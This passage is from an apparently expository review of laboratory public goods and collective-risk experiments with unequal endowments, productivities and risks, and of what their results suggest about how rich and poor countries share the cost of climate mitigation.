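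Under aligned inequality, the rich player has a productivity of 1.9. The same 48 units of money then produce 1.9 × 36 + 1.3 × 12 = 84 units of the good, and each player ends with 42. The rich player gains 6 and the poor player gains 30.

Hauser and colleagues worked out when the threat of losing a partner's future contributions is strong enough to keep both players giving in a repeated game. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the current one. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if, for each player i with partner j,

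δ × pⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − pᵢ/2) × eᵢ

The right side is what player i saves by giving nothing for one round. The left side is what player i gains in a round from the partner's full contribution, multiplied by the chance of another round. The proof uses the harshest response, in which a player who sees the other hold back never gives again, because if that threat can't sustain full cooperation, no other response can.

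Under misaligned inequality, the rich player saves 12.6 by giving nothing and gets only 11.4 from the poor player's full contribution, so contributing isn't worthwhile for the rich player even if the game is certain to continue. Under aligned inequality, the rich player saves only 1.8 by giving nothing and stands to lose the 7.8 that the poor player's contribution brings, so a 23% chance of another round is enough to make contributing worthwhile.

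Hauser and colleagues tested this with 436 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site. Players were in fixed pairs, and each pair shared 100 tokens a round. They played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another after each round from the twentieth on. The table shows their results next to the chance of another round that the formula requires. The surplus is the pair's payoff minus its endowment.

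| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Chance of another round needed | Average share given | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 25% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Endowment inequality | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 75% | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Productivity inequality | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 37% | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 23% | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.3, 1.9 | impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

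People gave more than 70% only in the three treatments that need less than a 50% chance of another round. This suggests a link, but the next round was certain for most of the game, and few players are likely to have calculated the chance needed.

Hauser and colleagues give two reasons why aligned inequality does well. The more productive player has more of the money to contribute. Full cooperation is also easier to sustain, because the less productive player, who pays more for each unit of the good, has less money to be tempted to keep. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, full cooperation is easiest when the more productive player starts with about 2.2 times as much money as the other.

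Too much inequality removes the benefit, because the poorer player has too little to withhold. By the same formula, full cooperation becomes impossible when the richer player's endowment is more than 13 times the poorer player's in the aligned case, 4 times when both have a productivity of 1.6, and 2.7 times in the misaligned case. The experiments used a ratio of 3, so the misaligned treatment is slightly beyond the limit.

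### Why rich players gave so little when misaligned

The incentive problem is smaller than the results might suggest. If the poor player in the 36 and 12 game gives everything and the rich player gives c, the rich player ends with 47.4 − 0.35c. This is more than their endowment of 36 as long as c is below 32.6, so they could give 90% of their endowment and still gain. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, rich players in the misaligned treatment gave about 40%.

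The larger effect may be that the players lose an obvious rule. When both gain from giving everything, they can easily settle on doing that. When the rich player has a good reason to refuse, the pair needs another rule, and equal contributions suit the rich player well. If both give 12, the rich player ends with 43.2 and the poor player with 19.2.

In 12.4% of rounds under misaligned inequality, both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. Hauser and colleagues counted a choice as reciprocal if a player gave at least as large a share of their endowment as the other had given in the previous round. Under misaligned inequality, poor players reciprocated in 86% of rounds and rich players in only 45%. In the other treatments, the rate was mostly between 70% and 90%.

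The supplement to *Social dilemmas among unequals* reports contributions and payoffs separately for the two players, which makes it possible to compare their burdens.

| Treatment | Rich player gives (of 75) | Poor player gives (of 25) | Rich player's net gain | Poor player's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment inequality | 35 (47%) | 14 (54%) | 3.8 | 25.6 |
| Aligned inequality | 55 (73%) | 18 (74%) | 9.2 | 45.8 |
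| Misaligned inequality | 30 (40%) | 16 (63%) | 4.5 | 18.5 |

The rich player gave more tokens in all three treatments. The poor player gave a clearly larger share of their endowment when productivities were equal or misaligned, and nearly the same share when inequality was aligned. Both players received the same amount of the good, and most of the money for it came from the rich player, so the poor player gained more in every treatment after subtracting contributions. This was true even in the treatment where the poor player gave 63% and the rich player 40%.

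Comparing two treatments also suggests what a transfer would do. Moving 25 tokens from the rich player to the poor but more productive one turns misaligned inequality into productivity inequality, where both have 50 tokens. The pair's average payoff was 123 tokens under misaligned inequality and 144 under productivity inequality. The player who would make the transfer earned 79.5 and 72.2 respectively, while the recipient earned 43.5 and 71.6. In the voluntary-provision model, a small transfer to a more productive player also benefits the donor, but this larger one would not, at least without some repayment. The recipient would gain more than enough to repay the donor, but would need a way to make a credible promise to do so.

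### Replication in Beijing

Wang and colleagues repeated these five linear treatments in a computer laboratory with 550 students at Beijing Normal University. They also ran five matching threshold treatments with another 554 students and six treatments for groups of four with 588 more. Everyone knew both players' endowments and productivities. In the two-player games, each student played two sessions, one in each role, with a different partner each time.

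The linear results were much the same as in the online experiment. Players gave about 70% of their endowments under full equality, productivity inequality and aligned inequality. They gave significantly less under endowment inequality and the least, about 55%, under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus and misaligned inequality the smallest. Both players gave their full endowments in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality, 26.1% under endowment inequality and 18.3% under misaligned inequality.

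Whenever endowments differed, the richer player gave more money but a smaller share of their endowment. The gap in shares was smallest under aligned inequality, as in the online experiment. In all three unequal-endowment treatments, payoffs were more equal than endowments, with the largest reduction in inequality under aligned inequality. Students in Beijing and online workers behaved very similarly, which is reassuring because the two experiments differed in country, setting and pay.

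Unlike in smaller groups, contributions in the four-player games, which had two players of each type, were similar under misaligned and aligned inequality. A larger group can remove the incentive problem. If productivities double along with group size, so that the net price of giving stays the same, full cooperation in the misaligned game pays every player 69.6, nearly twice the rich player's endowment. Aligned inequality still produced the largest surplus in groups of four, because contributing the same share of the endowments produced more.

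### Equal amounts or equal shares

In the threshold games, pairs reached the target most often when endowments were equal, both when productivity was equal and when it differed. They reached it significantly less often in all three treatments with unequal endowments, whether or not the richer player was also the more productive one. Failures were most common in the first few rounds, when many pairs gave too much or too little.

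Wang and colleagues set each target at half of what the pair could produce, and each player received 20 if the pair reached it. In the unequal treatments, one player had a productivity of 3 and the other had 1. The next table shows some ways to exactly reach the target when one player has 36 and the other has 12.

| Game and target | Rule | Rich player gives | Poor player gives | Rich player ends with | Poor player ends with |
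|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment inequality, 24 | Equal amounts | 12 | 12 | 44 | 20 |
| | Equal shares | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| Aligned inequality, 60 | Equal shares | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| | Rich player pays all | 20 | 0 | 36 | 32 |
| Misaligned inequality, 36 | Equal amounts | 9 | 9 | 47 | 23 |
| | Equal shares | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| | Poor player pays all | 0 | 12 | 56 | 20 |

When endowments are unequal, the rich player is 6 better off if both give equal amounts, and the poor player is 6 better off if both give equal shares of their endowments. If each follows the rule that benefits them, the rich player gives 12 and the poor player gives 6. Their total of 18 misses the target, and they end with 24 and 6. If each follows the rule that benefits the other, they give 18 and 12, which is 6 more than needed.

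This explains why unequal productivity alone did little harm. When both players have 24, equal amounts are also equal shares. Each gives 12, which reaches the target of 48 exactly, so the players have nothing to disagree about.

The explanation needs adjusting for aligned inequality, because equal amounts would mean 15 each and the poor player has only 12. The alternative to equal shares of endowment in that game is for the rich player to do more, since a contribution of 6 from the poor player reduces what the rich player must give by only 2. In a substantial proportion of groups, only the rich player contributed. As a result, the aligned threshold game was the one exception to the usual pattern, with the richer player giving more both in amount and as a share of endowment.

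Wang and colleagues had not predicted this outcome. It is the cheapest way to reach the target, costing 20 instead of the 24 that equal shares require, but all of the saving goes to the poor player. The rich player spends 20 to gain 20 and ends with 36, the same as if nobody had contributed. A rich player who accepts this cannot be strictly maximizing their own money. They may care about the other player's payoff, dislike waste, or prefer the certainty of reaching the target alone.

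Under misaligned inequality, the pair can fund the good most cheaply if the poor player contributes their whole endowment of 12, which brings the pair to 36. This is an equilibrium because the poor player ends with 20, instead of the 12 they would have without the good. The rich player ends with 56. Yet in this game, as in the other four, the most common outcome was for each player to give half of their endowment. People usually avoided putting the whole cost on the poorer player, although this would have halved the pair's total cost.

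Reciprocity, which drove giving in the linear games, mattered little in the threshold games. A player's contribution was weakly or negatively related to the other player's contribution in the previous round. This makes sense, since a player who sees the other give more can give less and still reach the target.

The harm from unequal endowments lasted longer in groups of four than in pairs. Success rates in the larger groups stayed low in every round under both aligned and misaligned inequality, whereas pairs struggled mostly in the early rounds. With more people, there are more ways to divide the burden, and nobody can settle the division with a single partner.

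### Estimating how much fairness matters

Wang and colleagues also built a simulation in which players respond to each other's last contribution and revise their strategies by introspection learning. A simulated player's utility is

payoff − β × |c₁ − c₂| / (larger endowment) − γ × |c₁/e₁ − c₂/e₂|

so β measures how much players dislike unequal amounts, and γ how much they dislike unequal shares. For the linear games, the best fit had β = 0 and γ = 14. If players with 36 and 12 both give 12, their shares differ by two-thirds, and each player loses 9.3 units of utility. That is almost as much as the poor player's whole endowment.

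In the threshold games, many combinations of β and γ fitted about equally well, but all of them had both values above zero, which is consistent with the idea that the two rules compete in these games. When Wang and colleagues fitted one pair of values to all ten two-player treatments, the fit was worse, and the simulated groups reached the target too often when endowments were unequal.

These estimates call for some caution. For each type of game, Wang and colleagues chose β, γ and the strength of selection to match only five average surpluses, so a good fit is fairly easy to get. The model also gives both players the same β and γ, which excludes the possibility that rich and poor players favor different rules. A better test would be to ask players which division they consider fair before they know their roles.

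Fairness judgments also depend on whether people can see each other's income. *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich* (Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2019) showed that players who don't know about differences in income tend to punish the poor and reward the rich, probably because poor players who give a large share of their income still give a small amount. Showing people each other's wealth may not solve the problem, however, since an experiment by Nishi and colleagues found that visible wealth lowered cooperation in networks.

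### Players' real wealth

In these experiments, a computer assigns people "rich" and "poor" roles for an hour. People who are poor outside the laboratory may behave differently from people assigned the poor role. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) provides some evidence from 2,591 adults in 134 villages in western Honduras.

The villagers played ten rounds in anonymous groups of five. Everyone received 12 lempiras a round. The researchers doubled each group's total contribution and divided it equally among its members, so each lempira given returned 0.4 to the giver. The money mattered to the players, who took home between about 98 and 290 lempiras, while a typical rural income there is about 50 a day.

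Players gave an average of 6.4 lempiras a round, and contributions fell from a little above 7 at the start to about 6. About 44% of players reported not having enough food at some point, which Papamichalis and colleagues use as their measure of poverty. After adjusting for age, sex, education, friendships and other characteristics, food-insecure players gave 0.02 lempiras less per round than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 less to 0.21 more, so any difference is unlikely to exceed about 4% of the average contribution.

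Other characteristics did predict giving. Men gave about 0.57 lempiras more than women, and more educated players and those with more friends gave slightly more. In a smaller sample of 1,983 players, financial autonomy (control over one's own money) was associated with giving 1.3 lempiras more per round. This difference is much larger than any linked to food insecurity, which suggests that controlling money may matter more than having enough of it. However, these are correlations, and food insecurity is a crude yes-or-no measure of wealth that can't distinguish comfortable households from those with just enough.

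If poorer villagers gave the same amounts as richer ones, they gave a larger share of their real means. Ten rounds at the average contribution cost 64 lempiras, which is more than a day's typical income and more than two days' income for a household earning half as much. But the researchers gave players the money, and the players may never have thought of it as part of their household budget.

Papamichalis and colleagues did not vary endowments or reveal anyone's wealth during play, so their experiment can't show how poor people respond to a partner they know to be rich. It does give some reason to doubt that real poverty makes people less willing to contribute when everyone has the same amount to spend.

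### What the games leave out

Players in the experiments by Hauser and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues received a new endowment every round, so a poor player who gave everything in one round had the same 12 or 25 in the next. Poor people and countries often can't recover so easily, and their welfare loss from giving may be much larger than these contributions suggest. On a logarithmic measure of welfare, giving one's whole endowment would be an infinite loss before adding the return from the public good, but no player in these games suffered such a loss.

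Players in these games also know exactly how productive everyone else is. Hauser and colleagues point out that finding the right amount of inequality is hard when productivity is uncertain, and that too much inequality is always harmful. Governments know each other's mitigation costs much less precisely, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

Experimenters found the benefit of aligned inequality by comparing different divisions of money among players whose productivity stayed fixed. This does not show that richer people would give more if they became richer. If poorer players produce the good more cheaply, the same findings support moving money to them. Hauser and colleagues also note that people care about reducing inequality for its own sake, which the group's total payoff does not measure.

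The players in Wang and colleagues' experiment could not talk to each other. Two people who disagree about whether to contribute equal amounts or equal shares might settle it quickly by talking, but governments have argued about similar rules for decades. It is therefore hard to tell whether these games make agreement look too difficult or too easy. Hilbe, who worked on both experiments, says in Nautilus' *How the Rich Imperil Cooperation* that solving the simple model does not solve the problem of climate change.

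The players also had equal stakes, and nobody's savings were at risk if the group failed. Having more to lose might lead a rich player to accept a larger share of the cost in the threshold game, or a poor player to accept the division in which they pay for everything.

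## Laboratory games with a shared risk of loss

In a collective-risk dilemma, players can lose the money they kept if their group fails. They also get one sum for the whole game, whereas players in the previous section's games received a new endowment every round.

In the original experiment by Milinski and colleagues, where everyone had €40, only about half of the groups reached the €120 target, even at a 90% risk of loss. Most later experimenters kept the target at half the group's money but gave players unequal endowments. If all players contribute the same proportion of their endowments to reach that target, each gives 50%, so anyone who gives more is making up for someone who gives less.

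### Poorer players giving the larger share

Vicens and colleagues ran the game with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. In the unequal groups, the six players had €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60, and the risk of loss was 90%. Every group, equal or unequal, reached the €120 target. The table compares the average amounts given with three rules that people might consider fair.

| Endowment | Equal final payoffs | Equal amounts | Equal shares | Average given |
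|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €0 | €20 | €10 | €14 (71%) |
| €30 | €10 | €20 | €15 | €20 (67%) |
| €50 | €30 | €20 | €25 | €26 (52%) |
| €60 | €40 | €20 | €30 | €28 (47%) |

After giving the average amount for their endowment, a player with €60 had €32 left and a player with €20 had about €6, so the richer player went from having three times as much as the poorer one to more than five times as much. With logarithmic utility, the welfare loss was 1.25 for the poorest player and 0.63 for the richest.

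The poorest players still did better than if nobody had given. In that case they would have kept €2 on average, and the richest €6. Reaching the target was therefore worth about €4 to the poorest and €26 to the richest.

The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.35 in the unequal groups. Vicens and colleagues report that it rose from 0 to 0.1806 in the equal groups, but the second number looks doubtful because it is also exactly the Gini coefficient of the unequal starting endowments. Some inequality must still have appeared in the equal groups, since 61% of those players gave more than half their money and the rest gave less as the target came closer. Such differences in giving probably also caused part of the increase in the unequal groups, which would have happened even if rich and poor players had given the same share on average.

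The players' stated views did not predict well how much they gave. Two-thirds agreed that people with more money should give more in proportion to it. Among the players with €60, those who held this view firmly gave €2.60 a round, and the others gave €3.05.

Malthouse and colleagues found a similar pattern online, in groups of four with a lower risk. Two players had £20 and two had £10. The group needed £30 and faced a 50% risk of loss if it fell short. In some groups, the players with the higher scores in an arithmetic test got the larger endowments, and in others a lottery decided. Players in a third set of groups knew only that one of these two methods had been used. The success rate was 90% in the third set and 75% in the other two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How the endowments were assigned had no detectable effect on how much the rich or the poor gave.

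Overall, the poor gave 62% of their money and the rich gave 48%. The gap was entirely in the groups that succeeded.

| | Rich players gave | Poor players gave | Gini coefficient at the end (0.17 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 49% | 68% | 0.30 |
| Groups that missed it | 41% | 40% | 0.20 |

Malthouse and colleagues conclude that poor players who gave more helped their groups succeed. The cause could also run the other way, with poor players giving more because their group was doing well.

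Success left the poor with less on average than if nobody had contributed. At a 50% risk of loss, a rich player in a group that gives nothing keeps £10 on average and a poor one keeps £5. In the successful groups, the rich kept about £10.10 and the poor about £3.20. Success removed the risk for everyone, but each poor player gave up about £1.80 on average for that certainty.

Poor players may have ended up giving more than they would have agreed to at the start because they decided one round at a time. Suppose a poor player has already given £6 and the group needs another £1.50 from them. Paying leaves £2.50 for certain, while refusing leaves a 50% chance of keeping £4, worth £2 on average, so paying makes sense at that point. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a rich player with £11 left, who can pay £1.50 to keep £9.50 instead of facing a gamble worth £5.50. Self-interest alone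 therefore doesn't explain why mostly poor players filled the gap. The rich players who did so were mainly those who didn't know whether their money came from skill or luck, and they gave more when their group fell behind schedule.

### Whether inequality makes groups fail

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni and colleagues (2011) found that unequal groups were less likely to reach the target. Successful groups tended to eliminate the inequality during the game, and their rich players signaled early on that they were willing to redistribute.

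Ending with equal amounts requires large contributions from the rich. Suppose three players have $50, three have $30, and the target is $120. For everyone to keep $20, the rich have to give $30 each and the poor $10. The rich then give 60% of their endowments and the poor 33%, the reverse of the pattern in Barcelona.

In experiments by Tavoni and colleagues, groups succeeded far more often when players could announce their intended contributions. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a common procedure for these announcements. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposes a total for the group and pledges a personal amount, and neither is binding.

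Such statements can have a small effect on the average contribution. Brown and Kroll (2017), in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*, compared their groups, which couldn't communicate, with similar groups that could make proposals in an experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues. When everyone had $40 and the target was $120, groups gave $121 on average with proposals and $115 without them. But a few dollars can decide whether a group reaches its target. Proposals may help unequal groups more, because their members also have to choose between giving equal amounts and giving equal shares of their money.

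*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication had no effect on genuine free-riders but helped cooperative players keep investing when their group had fallen behind.

Brown and Kroll did not find that unequal wealth made groups less likely to reach the target. They gave three students in each group $50 and the other three $30, with a 50% risk of loss. Unequal groups reached the target in 21 of 30 games, and groups where everyone had $40 did so in 18 of 30. This difference could easily be due to chance, especially since each set of 30 games came from only ten groups that played three times. Brown and Kroll also list two earlier collective-risk experiments, by Burton-Chellew and colleagues and by Milinski and colleagues, in which unequal wealth had no significant effect. According to Vicens and colleagues, the rich players in the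 Milinski experiment made up for missing contributions from the poor when the group had intermediate targets to meet. The harm that Tavoni and colleagues found is therefore not a general result. With about ten groups per treatment, an experiment can easily miss a real effect or show one by chance.

Brown and Kroll also ran a version in which every dollar given lowers the risk, which falls steadily from 100% if the group gives nothing to zero if it gives $120. In theory, players who care only about their average earnings should each give half the difference between their own endowment and what the others give, or nothing if the others give more than that endowment. In equilibrium, each rich player gives $12.50 and each poor player gives nothing, as Olson would expect. By contrast, when the risk stays at 50% until the group reaches the target, the only equilibrium in which such players reach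 it is for everyone to give half their endowment.

Groups gave far more than the theory predicted. When every dollar counted, unequal groups gave $116 on average, compared with a predicted $37.50. They also reached $120 in 18 of 33 games, while equal groups did so in 9 of 36. Brown and Kroll couldn't explain why inequality would help here and suspected it was an anomaly.

### One rich player and five poor ones

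The rich gave the larger share in a game from *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Students in Beijing played in groups of six, with one rich player representing the high-income countries and five poor players. The rich player had as much money as the other five combined, for example 120 points against 24 each. Reducing emissions by one unit cost the rich player two or three points and a poor player one point. Dong and colleagues based this difference on World Bank figures for GDP per kilogram of carbon dioxide.

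Without transfers, only 13 of 60 groups reached the target. The rich player gave 56% of their endowment on average and the poor players gave 36%. The rich player therefore paid more by amount and by share, and had the larger welfare loss on the logarithmic measure. The five poor players together still produced more of the reductions than the rich player, because each unit of money they gave bought a larger reduction.

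The difference from Barcelona may depend on whether a rich player can count on the others to reach the target without them. In one version of the Beijing game, the target was 90 units and the five poor players had 120 points between them. To reach the target without the rich player, each would have had to give 18 of their 24 points and keep 6, while giving nothing left them with 12 on average at a 50% risk of loss. They therefore had no reason to make up for a rich player who gave nothing. In Barcelona, the five players other than the richest could have raised the €120 by giving two-thirds of their money. They would have kept a third, more than the 10% they could expect to keep if the group failed.

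A lone rich player also cannot leave the contributing to another rich player. When Dong and colleagues ran groups of 12 with two rich players, coordination was harder.

In another 60 groups, the rich player could pay into a fund in each round, before anyone reduced emissions. The fund paid the poor players in proportion to their reductions, but they could not spend this money on further reductions. Forty-two of these groups succeeded.

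| Average share of endowment | Without transfers | With transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor player spends on reductions | 36% | 65% |
| Rich player spends on reductions | 56% | 8% |
| Rich player pays into the fund | – | 57% |
| Poor player ends with | 38% | 79% |
| Rich player ends with | 25% | 28% |

Here too, counting the transfers changes who bears the burden. The rich player had as much money as the five poor players combined, so a fund worth 57% of the rich player's endowment gave the poor an average of 57% of theirs. Net of these transfers, the poor spent about 7% of their endowments and the rich player about 66%.

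Both sides gained on average, but the poor gained far more than the rich player, who gained only three percentage points for financing a much more successful group. Both sides could gain because each of the rich player's points produced two or three times as much when a poor player did the work.

Of the 42 successful groups, 26 beat the target by no more than about 5%, and 6 of the 18 failed groups missed it by no more than about 5%. Many of the successful groups would have failed if a rich player had given slightly less.

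### Lower risk for the rich

In most of these games, failure is equally likely to ruin everyone. Burton-Chellew and colleagues varied both wealth and risk. Unequal wealth alone did little harm, as Brown and Kroll note, but cooperation collapsed when the poor also faced the greater risk. The rich gave proportionally less when they were safer. Vicens and colleagues report that some rich players were reluctant to give even when they faced the higher risk.

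Unequal risk can cause cooperation to collapse. If a player has a 60% chance of losing their savings when the group fails, they can gain on average by contributing up to 60% of their endowment to prevent that failure. Suppose two players have 60 and 20, and the target is 40. If both face a 60% risk, they are willing to contribute up to 36 and 12, which is more than enough. If the rich player's risk is 30% and the poor player's is 90%, each is willing to contribute up to 18. The total is only 36, so the group fails even though the poor player would contribute almost everything.

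Dong and colleagues also varied the two risks separately in three sets of ten groups without transfers. In every set, a unit of reductions cost the rich player three points.

| Rich player's risk | Poor players' risk | Rich player gave | Poor players gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 35% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 37% |

Rich players gave the most when their own risk was highest. They gave ten percentage points less when only the poor faced the greater risk than when everyone did. However, they did not give less when the poor became more vulnerable, and they still gave the larger share. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since contributions varied widely between groups.

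In a threshold game that Reindl ran to study vulnerability on its own, groups with unequal vulnerability reached the target as often as groups with equal vulnerability, but the more vulnerable players contributed more. If poor countries are the more vulnerable ones, they would bear more of the burden even when cooperation succeeds.

### Buying private protection

In the real world, rich people can often pay to lower their own risk. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) added this option to the game and ran it with 7,504 people. Each group of four had two rich players with 120 units of money and two poor players with 80. Over ten rounds, they could put money into a public solution that cost 160 and protected everyone, or into a private one that cost 60 and protected only the buyer. Anyone without protection at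 the end lost all their remaining money.

The public solution is much cheaper for the group. If it succeeds without waste, the four players keep 240 between them. If everyone buys private protection, they keep 160. The poor have the most to gain from the public solution:

| | Rich player keeps | Poor player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Public solution, everyone gives 40% | 72 | 48 |
| Public solution, everyone gives 40 units | 80 | 40 |
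| Everyone buys private protection | 60 | 20 |

A rich player can put 60 units into the public solution and, if it fails, still buy private protection with the other 60. A poor player who puts more than 20 into the public solution can no longer afford private protection. If both rich players buy private protection and contribute nothing to the public solution, the two poor players would have to spend all 160 of their units to fund it, leaving them with nothing to protect.

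Rich players bought private protection almost twice as often as poor players and gave a smaller share of their money to the public solution. Inequality increased in all 34 countries, and poor players often ended up unprotected. Early contributions and a willingness to give when others gave helped groups provide the public solution in every country. Players tended to prefer private solutions in countries whose cultures put more weight on hierarchy and public solutions in countries that value harmony.

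This is the strongest evidence that the pattern isn't limited to European students or visitors to a fair. The burden also differs from the one in Barcelona, where the poor gave a larger share and got the protection they paid for. In this game, they could give a larger share and still lose what they had left.

### Separating the explanations

The shared risk of loss explains why the poor give a lot, but not why they give a larger share than the rich. A poor player who faces a 90% risk of losing everything has little reason to free-ride. But a rich player faces the same risk and has more money to lose, so the shared risk predicts that the poor give at most an equal share.

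The rich seem to give a lower share of their endowment than the poor even without a shared risk of loss. Suchon and Théroude (2025) found this pattern when they pooled individual data from 24 published linear public goods games with unequal endowments, where players have no savings at risk.

A second possible explanation is that the experimenters limited how much players could give. In Barcelona the limit was €4 a round for ten rounds, so a player with €60 could give at most €40, or 67%, while a player with €20 could give everything. Malthouse and colleagues set a limit of £1.50 a round in their four-player game without private protection, so a rich player could give at most 75%. The next table shows how much of the permitted maximum each player gave.

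| Experiment | Most that rich and poor players could give | Share of endowment given, rich and poor | Share of the maximum given, rich and poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicens and colleagues, €60 and €20 | 67%, 100% | 47%, 71% | 70%, 71% |
| Malthouse and colleagues, £20 and £10 | 75%, 100% | 48%, 62% | 63%, 62% |
| Dong and colleagues, no transfers | 100%, 100% | 56%, 36% | 56%, 36% |

In the two experiments where the poor gave a larger share of their endowments than the rich, both groups gave almost the same fraction of what the rules allowed. In the Beijing game, where everyone could give everything, the rich gave the larger share. Vicens and colleagues describe the poorest players as generous and most of the richest as greedy. They found their most generous type only among players with low endowments, but players of that type gave far more than half their money, which the cap on contributions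 made difficult or impossible for the richest.

The size of the contribution steps may matter as much as the cap. Players in Barcelona could always choose €2, and in half of the games their only options were €0, €2 and €4. If all six players choose €2 every round, they reach the €120 target exactly, at a cost of 100% of the poorest player's endowment and 33% of the richest player's. In the four-player game, the middle option of £0.75 also reaches the target exactly, at a cost of 75% to the poor and 37.5% to the rich. Actual contributions in both experiments lie between this pattern and equal percentages of endowment. Some players may simply have chosen the middle option, especially in Barcelona, where they took about eight seconds over each round.

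The menu of allowed contributions can't be the whole explanation. In the linear games of Hauser and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, rich and poor players could both give everything, and the poor still usually gave the larger share. The Beijing game also differs from the others in having only one rich player and unequal costs, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered. A clean test would change only the menu. Brown and Kroll come closest, because they let every player give up to 10% of their endowment in each round. They analyzed success rates and group totals, so comparing rich and poor players in their data would be an easy next step.

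Players' ideas about fairness explain less of their giving than one might expect. Before the four-player game, Malthouse and colleagues asked everyone how much each type of player should fairly contribute in total. The average answers were 37.5% for the rich and 40.4% for the poor, which would have raised only £23 of the £30 needed. People leaned towards their own side. About 32% of the rich thought that the poor should give a larger share than the rich, compared with 15% of the poor, and 23% of the poor thought that the rich should give the larger share, compared with 7% of the rich. But the poor went on to give 62%, far more than either side had called fair. Their extra giving looks more like a reaction to the risk of failure than an attempt to follow a fairness rule.

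Everyone faced the same risk in Barcelona and in the four-player game, so lower risk for the rich can't explain those results. It is a separate cause that adds to the others. The Beijing sessions give the most direct evidence for it here, because the rich player's risk changed while the poor players' risk, the endowments and the costs stayed the same.

How rich players got their money had little effect in either experiment by Malthouse and colleagues. But neither experiment tested the source of wealth that matters most in climate negotiations. Rich countries became rich partly by burning the fuel that caused the problem, whereas the players won a lottery or an arithmetic test, which did not endanger the rest of their group. Testing historical responsibility would require a game in which players first earn money by raising the target or the risk, and then decide who pays. People may well expect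 more from a player who caused the danger than from one who was lucky, though the player who caused it may disagree.

### Small sums and players who stand for countries

The amounts at stake were small, and the players had only just received them. Players in Barcelona took home about €18 on average, and the online players in the four-player game earned an average bonus of £6.69. Someone who loses £10 they received an hour ago loses far less than a poor household or country would in a real disaster. Poor players may therefore have felt freer to give 60% or 70% than they would have with their own savings.

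The games were also short, and Vicens and colleagues point out that poor players might eventually stop giving more than their share if they had to do it for years. Their experiment couldn't show whether the rich would then step in, but they think the results of Milinski and colleagues' game with intermediate targets suggest that the rich might.

Groups in most of these games knew exactly how much they needed to contribute. When Brown and Kroll told players only that the target lay somewhere between $0 and $120, groups gave about 79% of the safe total of $120 on average, and none reached it, whether endowments were equal or unequal. Governments don't know exactly where dangerous warming begins, so the high success rates in Barcelona probably overstate how often they would succeed.

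Players could also see what everyone else had given, and nobody doubted the numbers. In the Beijing game, payments from the fund depended on each poor player's reductions, which the computer recorded exactly. Dong and colleagues expect transfers to work even if the measurement is slightly inaccurate, as long as the payments are large enough. With real emissions, a donor also has to estimate what the recipient would have emitted without the money.

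The hardest step in applying these results is going from individuals to states. A government spends other people's money, answers to voters or a ruling party, and may abandon an agreement its predecessor signed. A poor country with a large population can also have a large economy, so it may resemble the rich player in the Beijing game more than the poor players. The game was run in 34 countries to test whether people differ around the world, but the players still decided as individuals.

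The effects of risk and of being indispensable are more likely to carry over to governments because they depend less on psychology. A government has less reason to pay for protection it can get more cheaply on its own, and less reason to hold back when nobody else can fill the gap. The effects of menus and middle options are less likely to carry over because governments choose their own pledges and can see what a pledge costs relative to their income.

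## Estimates of what mitigation costs rich and poor countries

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets what a unit of the public good costs each player. Economists have to estimate this cost for countries, and their estimates depend partly on how they assume the world will divide mitigation.

### Cutting where it is cheapest

A country's marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more ton of emissions. It usually rises as the country cuts more, because people take the cheap options first.

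Suppose a rich country and a poor country each have 100 million people. Consumption per person is $50,000 a year in the rich country and $5,000 in the poor one. Together they have to cut emissions by 300 million tons. The marginal cost of cutting a ton rises by $1 for every million tons the rich country cuts, and by 50 cents for every million tons the poor country cuts.

If each country cuts 150 million tons, the last ton costs $150 in the rich country and $75 in the poor one, so moving one ton of cuts to the poor country saves $75. Moving more tons keeps saving money until the last ton costs $100 in both countries, when the rich country cuts 100 million tons and the poor one cuts 200 million. The total cost is then $15 billion, the lowest possible. But the poor country pays $10 billion of it, or 2% of its consumption, while the rich country pays $5 billion, or 0.1%.

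A uniform carbon price produces the same division without a central plan, because every firm makes all the cuts that cost less than the price. Most global models therefore assume a uniform price by default, but Brutschin and colleagues (2025) used eight such models to explore scenarios that shift early cuts to regions with more capacity to make them.

It is uncertain whether emissions cuts are cheaper in poorer countries. Chichilnisky (1993), in *The abatement of carbon emissions in industrial and developing countries*, objected that the evidence came from simulations, whose results partly reflect what modelers assume about technology. She also saw a motive for free-riding in the claim, since each side would like to hear that the other can cut emissions more cheaply. Some cuts also need a large investment before they save anything. Switching to unleaded gasoline, for example, can mean rebuilding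 refineries and replacing cars.

### How models produce regional costs

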